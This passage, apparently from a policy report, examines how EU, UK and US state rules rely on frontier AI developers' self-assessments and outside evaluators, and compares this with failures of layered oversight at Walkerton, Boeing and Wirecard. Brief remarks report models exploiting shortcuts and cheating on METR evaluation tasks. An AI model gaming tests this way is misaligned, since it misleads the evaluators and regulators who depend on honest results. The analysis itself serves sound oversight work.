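The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, thought the UK arrangement was failing and complained of "testing without teeth" in *Safety first?* (2024). Three of the four major developers had not given the government institute the early access to their latest models that it had asked for. Even when the government institute got access, it could usually only send the model prompts and read the replies, without seeing the training data. A company could also change the model after the test, so the public might use a version the institute had not examined.

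The article compared this with letting a drug company set the standards for testing its own drugs, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It called for the institute and other regulators to have legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that regulating AI might cost more.

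Some of this criticism is out of date. By November 2026 the institute was testing one of OpenAI's most capable models before its release, though OpenAI could have refused. The article also went too far in calling evaluations "meaningless" without enforcement powers, since a company may fix a fault a tester points out, and customers can act on published results. But its main complaint is consistent with the Belfer researchers' finding that binding action hardly ever followed an adverse result.

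There is a reasonable case for keeping testers and enforcers apart. The UK institute has said that the science is too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe. If it had to approve every release, it would have to rule on questions that its tests cannot settle, and other checkers would have more reason to check less carefully. It also hopes to be a "constructive partner" to developers, for instance by showing them which attacks get past their safeguards. A company might be less open with an office that could use what it learned to stop a launch. This is plausible, but the companies that withheld access in 2024 withheld it from an institute that had no power to block releases.

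Power over releases can also be abused for political ends. The James Madison Institute worries that officials could block models to win concessions from their makers, and prefers voluntary testing for that reason. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the approvals of June 2026 were "opaque, almost vibes-based" and that the government had not hired the experts it needed. Amodei wanted any power to block releases to come with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

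These are objections to giving the testers a veto, but another body could hold one. That body could receive the testers' findings and give public reasons for its decision, while the testers kept working closely with developers. It would need to know the limits of each test, including whether the model's safeguards were on. The US already has a tester and an enforcer in separate offices of the Commerce Department, but has published no rule on what the enforcer must do when the tester finds a danger.

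## How regulators rely on developers' assessments of themselves

A regulator that can fine a developer or recall its model still has to find out whether the model is dangerous. The frontier AI rules of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois leave most of that work to the developer, which decides how much risk is acceptable, tests the model and reports the result. The rules differ in how much the regulator can check for itself and in the consequences for a developer if its report is wrong.

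Only the EU and California rules were in force by December 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois will not require developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

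### Facts, standards and judgements

A regulator that accepts a developer's report may be relying on the developer's facts, its choice of standard, or its judgement that the model met the standard. Suppose a developer's framework defines a model as dangerous in biology if it raises the share of novices who can complete certain laboratory tasks by 30 percentage points. The developer runs a trial in which 24 of 40 novices succeed with the model's help and 15 of 40 without it. The gain is 22.5 points, so the developer reports that the model is below the threshold.

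The regulator relies on the company's facts if it accepts that the trial happened as described and that the novices had the model at its most capable. It relies on the company's standard if it accepts 30 points as the right threshold. It relies on the company's judgement if it accepts that this result puts the model below the threshold. That judgement is less certain than it looks because the trial had so few people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 44 points, so the true gain could easily be above 30.

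Repeating the trial might reveal factual errors, and comparing the decision with the framework might reveal errors of judgement, provided the framework explained how to treat uncertainty. Neither check would show that the 30-point threshold was too generous, because both start from that threshold. Yet the threshold determines how much risk the public bears, so a regulator gives up more by accepting the company's threshold than by accepting its calculations.

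### The EU's rules and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. Developers can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still disagree with a developer that has signed it about whether the developer complies.

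The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, which would help in the case of the 40-person comparison, but it chooses the size of the margin.

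The AI Office sees much more of this process than the public does. Developers must give it their unredacted framework and, before a model goes on sale, a report that justifies the release and includes all the relevant test results. They must also explain in the report whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The office could therefore learn which findings a company acted on without announcing it, which the Belfer researchers could not learn from public documents.

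The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. Reading samples can reveal problems that don't show up in a score, as when reviewers found that GPT-5.4 had exploited shortcuts in METR's tasks. But if 5 percent of a test's runs had gone wrong, five random samples would include a bad run only about 23 percent of the time, while a hundred would almost certainly include one. The first five are therefore useful mainly if officials are willing to ask for more.

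Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, far longer than the few days some evaluators say they now get. The developer may rely on an evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff.

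Under one of two exceptions, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This seems reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, though it means a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing rather than a delay.

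The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If the company showed that Opus was safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two, it would have very little work to do on them. The exception saves effort where a second full assessment would probably find nothing new. The developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences.

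The difficulty lies in how a reference model comes to count as safe. A model qualifies if its developer completed the full assessment and judged the risks acceptable, and the AI Office received the report, which it does not have to approve. A model also qualifies if it was already on the market when the Code appeared, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because an older one counts as safe, even if no outsider had tested the older one under the Code either. If officials then looked less closely at the new model because it resembled one already on file, the reliance would be circular.

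The wording makes this possible, but there is no evidence that it has happened. The benchmark condition also limits the danger, since a much more capable model would not qualify. But if the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### Three American laws built on one template

California, New York and Illinois have adopted very similar rules, and most of the duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of how far third-party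 evaluators took part, though a developer that used no such evaluators could simply report that.

In an analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The Legislature also acknowledged its reliance on companies, declaring in the bill that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

SB 53 changed the voluntary system by making it illegal for a developer to break its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change so fast, but a company could also raise a threshold it expected to cross. The law may also encourage cautious lawyers to keep promises vague, since vague promises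 are harder to break. Publication provides some protection, because critics can compare the old and new versions.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act required third-party review of a developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to explain how they use third parties but doesn't require them to use any.

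The amended act also creates a rule-making office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and to publish or report additional information. New York could therefore check more than California does without passing another law. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for a harm. That is fair to a wrongly accused company, but it could also help a developer shift blame to an evaluator.

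The third law adds an independent audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the law as part of an effort to create a national standard state by state. The table compares the four sets of rules, and its EU column assumes that the developer follows the Code.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | Developer, for at least four named risks | Developer | Developer | Developer |
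| Who tests the model | Developer and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer; outside testing is optional | Developer; outside testing is optional | Developer; outside testing is optional, but an auditor reviews compliance every year |
| What the developer reports | Unredacted framework and a detailed report to the AI Office before release | Public framework and summaries; risks from internal use to the state | As in California, plus anything the new office's rules add | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
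| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident in the state laws | – | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the authority can verify itself | It can demand documents and access to the model | The act gives it no power to test a model | The act gives it no power to test a model | It can read the redacted audit, but the act gives it no power to test a model |
| If the report is wrong | Corrective measures, recall, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

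### What an Illinois auditor would and would not find

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the mandatory audit as the most notable feature that Illinois added to the shared template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material it reasonably needs.

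An audit of this kind mainly checks the developer's judgement that it met its own standard. In the hypothetical biology trial, the auditor might discover that the company had promised a larger trial, or that managers had released the model before seeing the results. It would have no duty to say whether 30 points was a sensible threshold, and the act does not require it to repeat the trial or test the model at all.

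The auditor may also check some facts. The section of the act being audited forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor could compare the company's published summary with its original records. A less thorough one could confirm only that a summary exists and that the right person signed it, much as Lockheed's quality assurance staff confirmed the signatures on the Milstar report. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but as Krywko noted, the field has no standard for a rigorous AI audit, so much will depend on what the first auditors choose to check in 2028.

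The state learns less than the auditor. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials would then be relying on a report that the developer had redacted, written by an auditor the developer chose and paid. They could still learn a good deal, because the auditor must describe any material deviations, its methods and its conflicts of interest. The developer must also describe each redaction and give its reasons, as far as secrecy allows.

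In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that the law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An audit requirement can be too narrow because it doesn't cover some employers, or because those it covers can pass an audit that never examines the harmful practice.

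Illinois's law is limited in both whom it covers and what it requires. A company with a very capable model but less than $500 million in revenue does not need an auditor, and a company that does need one can pass with a weak framework. The hiring law is only a rough guide, since it applied to employers using many different tools, while the Illinois law applies to a few large, well-known companies. Those companies will find it hard to avoid the audit by claiming that the law does not cover them, so the weak standard is the more serious problem.

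### The case for relying on developers

A regulator has good reason to start from the developer's own assessment, because the developer has the best access to the facts and outsiders find it hard to design a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in other expertise, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A regulator that insisted on its own tests might produce worse evidence than the developer.

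It would also need many more people. Suppose ten developers each released three major models a year and, for each model, the AI Office assigned three people to spend 20 working days on each of the Code's four named risks. That would take 7,200 working days a year, or about 33 full-time staff. The office's evaluation unit has 36 people, so about three would be left to read the developers' reports and investigate incidents.

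The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter anticipated this problem. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the unit's existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines took up so much of their time that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They pointed out that the UK's institute had done better at recruiting technical experts because it paid more and hired faster.

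Their statement also helps explain why legislators let developers choose their own thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold covered a handful of models when the act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. A legal limit on a model's biological or hacking abilities could go out of date just as quickly, and a legislature may take years to amend it, while a company can revise its own framework in a month.

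These arguments support relying on a developer's facts more strongly than relying on its standard for acceptable risk, because nobody else can produce most of the facts. A regulator can decide how large a risk of a biological attack is tolerable without access to a company's computers, although it may need expert help to turn that decision into a test. The EU rules come closest to separating the facts from the standard, since the AI Office can reject a developer's reasons for calling a risk acceptable, but it would have to do so case by case, without a published limit of its own.

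### Powers that give reliance some backing

Relying on a developer's facts is safer if the developer expects someone to check them. The AI Office has the strongest powers to check, because it can demand documents and obtain access to a model. Even occasional use of those powers could make developers more careful in every report, as long as they cannot predict which claims the office will check. The American state acts contain no comparable power, although an attorney general who sued a developer could obtain evidence through ordinary litigation.

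Employees can also reveal what a report leaves out. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the disclosure. If an employee in California shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

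An employee could hand over evidence of mutual deference, such as a message cancelling a test because an evaluator is involved. But the protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the message reveals a specific and substantial danger or a violation. Cancelling a test that the framework never promised might not count as either. It is also doubtful that the protection covers people who work for outside evaluators.

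The state fines are small for companies of this size. The threshold for a large developer under these laws is $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. A developer could commit several violations at once, and a public lawsuit might cost it more in lost customers than in fines. Still, delaying a major release by a week could easily cost more than the maximum state fine.

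All three state laws also exempt a developer from liability for a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, companies might disclose as little as possible for fear of being punished for honest mistakes. But a regulator that relied on a sincere, reasonable but mistaken assessment could not punish the developer for that statement, and the public would still face the risk.

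SB 53's ban on false statements may strengthen the assurances that evaluators rely on. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it could plausibly cover a developer's answers to an evaluator's questionnaire if they concerned catastrophic risk. It was not yet in force when OpenAI gave its answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but it was when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. By then, a dishonest answer might have led to a legal penalty as well as damaging OpenAI's reputation.

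The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices under law that long predates frontier AI laws, and in 2026 it opened inquiries into AI companies. The agency could use this power against a company that misled customers about its safeguards, even in a state with no frontier AI law. The power is less suited to a company that truthfully describes a weak standard, because the problem is the standard rather than deception.

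### Challenges to a developer's own assessment

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so authorities there cannot yet have challenged an assessment under them. The AI Office took a first step in August 2026 by sending formal requests for information, but a request does not mean the office has found a report wrong. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53.

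In June 2026, the US government overrode a developer's judgement by forcing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, but it used export controls rather than any of these laws. The episode did not establish what standard Anthropic had failed to meet.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early-warning threshold for automated research suggests that a developer's judgement would be hard to challenge under the state laws. A state attorney general who agreed with METR would have to show that Anthropic had broken its own framework, or had made a materially false or misleading statement that was unreasonable or in bad faith. Anthropic could reply that experts disagreed about the evidence and that it had written the threshold itself.

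## When layered checks failed in water supply, aviation and finance

Outsiders can rarely find out what one AI checker believed another was doing, because the contracts and internal messages are private. After a disaster in an older industry, an official inquiry can question the people involved and read their files. Three such inquiries examined contaminated water in Canada, two airliner crashes and a German accounting fraud. Their findings are detailed enough to assess whether the three conditions for mutual deference held: one party did less because another was checking, the other's check did not cover the matter, and the reliance was circular. Because inquiries follow disasters, these cases cannot show how often relying on another checker works well.

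### Walkerton's water

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into the water supply of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. The judge who led the public inquiry heard 114 witnesses over nine months (O'Connor, 2002, *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*).

Four organisations were supposed to keep the water safe. The town's utility ran the wells and added chlorine, and a laboratory tested its samples. Ontario's environment ministry regulated the utility. The local health unit could tell residents to boil their water.

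Heavy rain washed manure into the shallow Well 5, where the contamination used up the chlorine. Anyone who measured the chlorine left in the water would almost certainly have found none. But for more than 20 years the utility's staff had skipped this measurement on most days and written down invented figures. The staff often drank the untreated water at the wells. They skipped the measurement because they thought this water was safe, not because they were relying on another checker.

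The ministry could have caught this two years earlier. Its inspectors visited in 1998 and reported that a significant number of samples of treated water contained *E. coli*, that the water needed more chlorine, and that the utility was taking too few samples. Several bodies received the report.

| Who had the 1998 report | What they did | Whom they relied on | O'Connor's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
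| Environment ministry | Told the utility to fix the problems, but had not scheduled another inspection two years later | The utility | It should have issued a legal order and inspected again |
| The utility's elected commissioners | Accepted the manager's promise to fix the problems | The manager, Stan Koebel | They should have done more |
| Town council | Left it to the commissioners | The commissioners | Not unreasonable |
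| Local health inspector | Read the report and filed it | The ministry | Appropriate |

The health inspector is a clear example of someone doing less because of another checker. He normally responded to a bad water test by contacting the utility to make sure it took new samples and maintained chlorine levels. He did not contact the utility after receiving the inspection report, because he assumed the ministry would deal with it.

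O'Connor did not blame the inspector, because the ministry was the regulator, nobody had given him written instructions, and the health unit probably could not have changed how the utility ran its wells. But Leveson, Daouk and colleagues argue in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis* that both the ministry and the inspector should have followed up. Using Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control, they describe this as a coordination problem in an area of overlapping control. The inspector's assumption was natural, but he could have called the ministry and asked whether it planned to return.

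The ministry relied on the utility's repeated assurances, not on the health unit, so the reliance was not circular. The commissioners likewise accepted Koebel's assurances. All these parties ended up depending on Koebel, who knew that his staff were breaking the rules.

### What the laboratory did not pass on

The health unit was more careful about laboratory results. In 1996 the Ontario government stopped testing water for towns, which left most of them to hire private laboratories. The health unit asked the ministry whether it would still be told about bad results, and the ministry assured it, in writing and at a meeting, that it would. The health unit's reliance looks justified because it asked first, but the ministry was promising something it did not control. Its instruction that laboratories report bad results was a guideline they did not have to follow.

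The arrangement partly worked until April 2000, because the utility's first private laboratory chose to follow the guideline. Its president had spent 22 years as a government microbiologist. According to Leveson and colleagues, the laboratory told the ministry five times between January and April that it had found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting into the supply. Each time, the ministry phoned the utility, accepted its assurance that it was fixing the problem, and did not tell the health unit.

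Price competition then led this laboratory to stop routine testing, and the utility hired A&L Canada Laboratories. Evidence to the Walkerton Inquiry showed that A&L was mainly an agricultural laboratory, had no accreditation for these bacterial tests and did not know about the guideline. It treated the results as confidential to its client, and on 17 May it told only Koebel that the samples contained *E. coli*.

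The health unit phoned Koebel twice on 19 May and twice on 20 May. He hid the results each time, because he did not want officials to learn that he had run another well without chlorine. The health unit believed him and told worried callers that the water was not the problem. On 21 May, it told residents to boil their water. O'Connor found that if either Koebel or the laboratory had passed on the results, the warning would have come by 19 May and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, though probably none of the deaths.

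At Walkerton, two government ministers came closest to mutual deference. In 1997 the health minister wrote to the environment minister asking for a law on reporting bad results, and called the lack of one a "serious oversight". The environment minister replied that the guideline already made everyone's duties clear, and invited him to take the matter to a committee that included both ministries. He later testified that he had expected a proposal from the committee and never checked what had happened to it. Three of the four committee members who testified did not recall any discussion of laboratories failing to report.

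The health minister had left the problem to the environment minister, who left it to a committee that included the health minister's staff. Officials may instead have understood the gap and expected any proposal to fail. O'Connor thought the government's hostility to new regulations was at least part of the reason it passed no law.

The biggest failure at Walkerton, the lack of automatic monitors at Well 5, did not involve relying on another checker. The monitors would have raised an alarm and prevented the outbreak. The ministry had called for them on vulnerable wells since 1994, but it had no programme for finding older wells that needed them, and its inspectors did not know to look in the files that described Well 5. The ministry had also lost more than 750 staff, over 30 percent of the total, to budget cuts. Deceit and misplaced reliance delayed the warning, but the contamination got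 through mostly because of error and a lack of resources.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in 2017. After the crashes, it invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the aircraft. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

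The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people doing this work. The FAA office that supervised them had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA first delegated approval of about 40 percent of the plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that too.

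Most aviation authorities delegate, and the reviewers thought delegation safe if the authority stays closely involved. But here some of the same people carried out both the first check and the second. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA showed signs of undue pressure, and they had to try to solve any issue they had difficulty with inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to understand what it was delegating. Boeing designed the software for certain high-speed turns. During flight tests it extended MCAS to low speeds but did not update the safety assessment. That assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, while the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it, and they considered high speed the more critical case.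 The documents they gave the FAA described MCAS in fragments, and some never mentioned the extension to low speeds.

Boeing's safety case also relied on pilots, as the last safeguard, to notice the unwanted movement and correct it at once. But pilots had not heard of MCAS, and its description had been removed from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result of that removal, the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of the software and could not judge what pilots needed to learn.

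Deceit also played a part. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. The deceit does not explain why the FAA had delegated the safety documents, because a different part of the agency made that decision.

The first two conditions for mutual deference were therefore met. The FAA did less because Boeing's people were checking, and their check missed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, written by people who certify aircraft for a living, concluded with hindsight that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The reviewers reported no sign that Boeing had tested MCAS less thoroughly because it expected the FAA to catch its mistakes, so the third condition is missing. This was one-way reliance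 by an understaffed regulator that lacked the information to supervise properly.

Aviation authorities usually validate the certificate from the country where an aircraft was designed rather than repeat all the work. An Asian regulator that accepted the FAA's approval was therefore also accepting some checks that Boeing had carried out on the FAA's behalf. The European authority had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures as evidence for certification, but Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document. Even that analysis might not have exposed the problem, because Boeing had not updated it to include MCAS.

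The reviewers examined the American process, so their findings do not show how much testing foreign authorities had dropped because they relied on the FAA. Foreign trust in the FAA fell quickly, but only after the second crash, when China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the review as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation authorities.

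### Wirecard and the two German authorities

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. At the time, two bodies checked the accounts of listed companies in Germany. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation, examined them first, but needed the company's consent. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could step in if the company refused to cooperate or disputed the result, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

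The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators in the EU, compared what the two bodies did in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The most important question was whether the business Wirecard said it conducted through partner companies was real. In the first half of 2018, the questionable partners accounted for 51 percent of Wirecard's reported sales and about €250 million of gross profit, while its entire operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation was €245 million.

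FREP had examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts and found no material error. It did not select the 2015 to 2017 accounts for examination, despite press allegations, and BaFin did not ask it to. In February 2019 BaFin requested an examination of more recent accounts. The press made serious allegations about Wirecard's partner business early that year, but the two bodies did not extend the examination to it until October.

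When ESMA asked them about their duties, they gave incompatible answers.

| Question | FREP's answer | BaFin's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act if a company's top managers may be committing fraud? | BaFin could have taken over the examination | FREP remained responsible, and an allegation of fraud gave BaFin no legal basis for taking over |
| What did the two agree at a meeting in October 2015? | The system is not designed to investigate suspected crimes | Only that neither body has the powers to investigate them fully |
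| Must FREP report to BaFin during an examination? | FREP had doubted that it must | Yes |

In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate the allegations. FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results, while BaFin waited for FREP. BaFin saw no reason to object to FREP's decision because KPMG reportedly had a budget of €10 million and up to 40 people, while FREP's budget for special examinations had been €400,000 in 2018. BaFin first asked FREP for a report on the unfinished examination after KPMG published its findings in April 2020, some 14 months after BaFin had requested the examination.

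A second problem was that only the public prosecutor had full powers to investigate a fraud, but the prosecutor depended partly on BaFin and FREP to report suspicions. Both bodies believed they needed strong evidence before doing so, yet they had limited power to collect it. If a company's managers are lying, the evidence has to come from outside the company, and FREP could not demand it. BaFin could question a company's auditors once it took over, but could not require a bank to say whether an account existed.

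Wirecard comes closest of the three cases to mutual deference. BaFin did less because FREP was checking, and ESMA recommended that BaFin stop relying solely on FREP's review of the press. Neither BaFin nor FREP thought it was responsible for investigating fraud by top managers, and each expected the other to do it. However, both said this after Wirecard collapsed, when they had reason to shift the blame. The 2015 meeting is better evidence of what they believed before the collapse, but they disagree about its outcome.

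The mutual deference around Wirecard was incomplete. Journalists kept asking questions, and KPMG's report contained what BaFin called "red flags", though BaFin thought they might indicate only bad bookkeeping. On 16 June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, told BaFin that someone had falsified the confirmations of the missing money. BaFin alerted the prosecutor two days later.

EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years before that. ESMA's review did not examine EY's audits, so it does not show whether EY was reassured because FREP had found nothing wrong. Germany's audit oversight body later concluded that EY had breached its professional duties, and in 2023 fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

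ESMA judged that both authorities had adequate resources for their ordinary work, so understaffing explains less here than at Walkerton or the FAA. Deceit explains how the fraud began and why it was hard to see. ESMA acknowledged that even with broader powers the authorities might not have been able to alert the prosecutor sooner. The confusion over roles probably prolonged the fraud, but nobody can say by how many months.

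### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Inquiries can suggest what went wrong, but they cannot test a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested one in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the job.

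The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
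- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people.

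The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. Honest reports therefore seem to have helped because the regulator was able and ready to act on them.

The four changes were made together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Repeating measurements is a cheap way to deter falsification, even when only a few are repeated. If engineers repeat one reading in five, and an auditor has falsified ten, there is about an 89 percent chance that they will repeat at least one of the false ones.

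The auditors in Gujarat had a conflict of interest. They knew what to measure and had no second auditor to rely on, so mutual deference was not the problem. The experiment shows that changing how a checker is paid and supervised can make its reports more honest, and so safer for a regulator to use, but it does not show what happens when two honest checkers each expect the other to check more carefully.

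### When two auditors sign one opinion

Joint audits are a closer parallel to that problem. Two accounting firms divide the audit of one company, review each other's work and sign a single opinion, for which both are responsible. France has required this of many companies for decades. Supporters hope that two firms will notice more than one would and be harder for the company to pressure.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) questioned this in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their mathematical model, each firm chooses how much to spend on gathering evidence. Better evidence from one firm protects both from signing a false opinion, but that firm pays for it alone, so each is tempted to let the other do the work. In the model, pairing a large firm with a small one could produce weaker evidence than a single large firm would. People in the laboratory studies of double-checking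 also put in less effort when nobody would evaluate their individual share.

The evidence from real companies is mixed. Zerni and colleagues (2012) studied Swedish companies that chose joint audits voluntarily and found signs of better accounts, such as smaller unexplained gaps between reported profit and cash. But a company that volunteers for a second auditor may already be more careful than its competitors. Denmark offers a better comparison because it abolished compulsory joint audits in 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits had cost more but found no clear evidence that they had improved the accounts.

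These studies use a company's published figures as a proxy for audit quality, but those figures also depend on how its managers behave. The studies do not measure how many hours each audit firm worked or what it left to the other. If one firm cut back and the other made up for it, the accounts could look the same. So the evidence on joint audits gives little support to the claim that a second auditor reliably adds protection, but it does not show that the two firms were shirking.

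### What carries over to AI

Water supply, aviation and finance all had standards that could be used to check the work of the people responsible for oversight. Ontario's guideline called for 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre after 15 minutes, and it is possible to confirm whether a bank holds a company's money. O'Connor could say who had failed at Walkerton because he knew what a competent operator would have measured and what the result should have been.

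Gujarat's engineers could catch a false reading because two honest people measuring the same chimney should get similar results. AI evaluators often lack such a standard. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating, so a very different number from a second evaluator who repeated the test would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest.

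Even when a safety standard is precise, a company can be too generous to itself in calculating whether it complies. The rules required a dangerous failure of MCAS to have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. That allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of one in 10,000. The industry had a usual method for this calculation, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review could identify the problem by noting that Boeing had not followed it. A reviewer who thinks an AI developer has been too generous with its safety margin may have no usual method to cite, only their own opinion.

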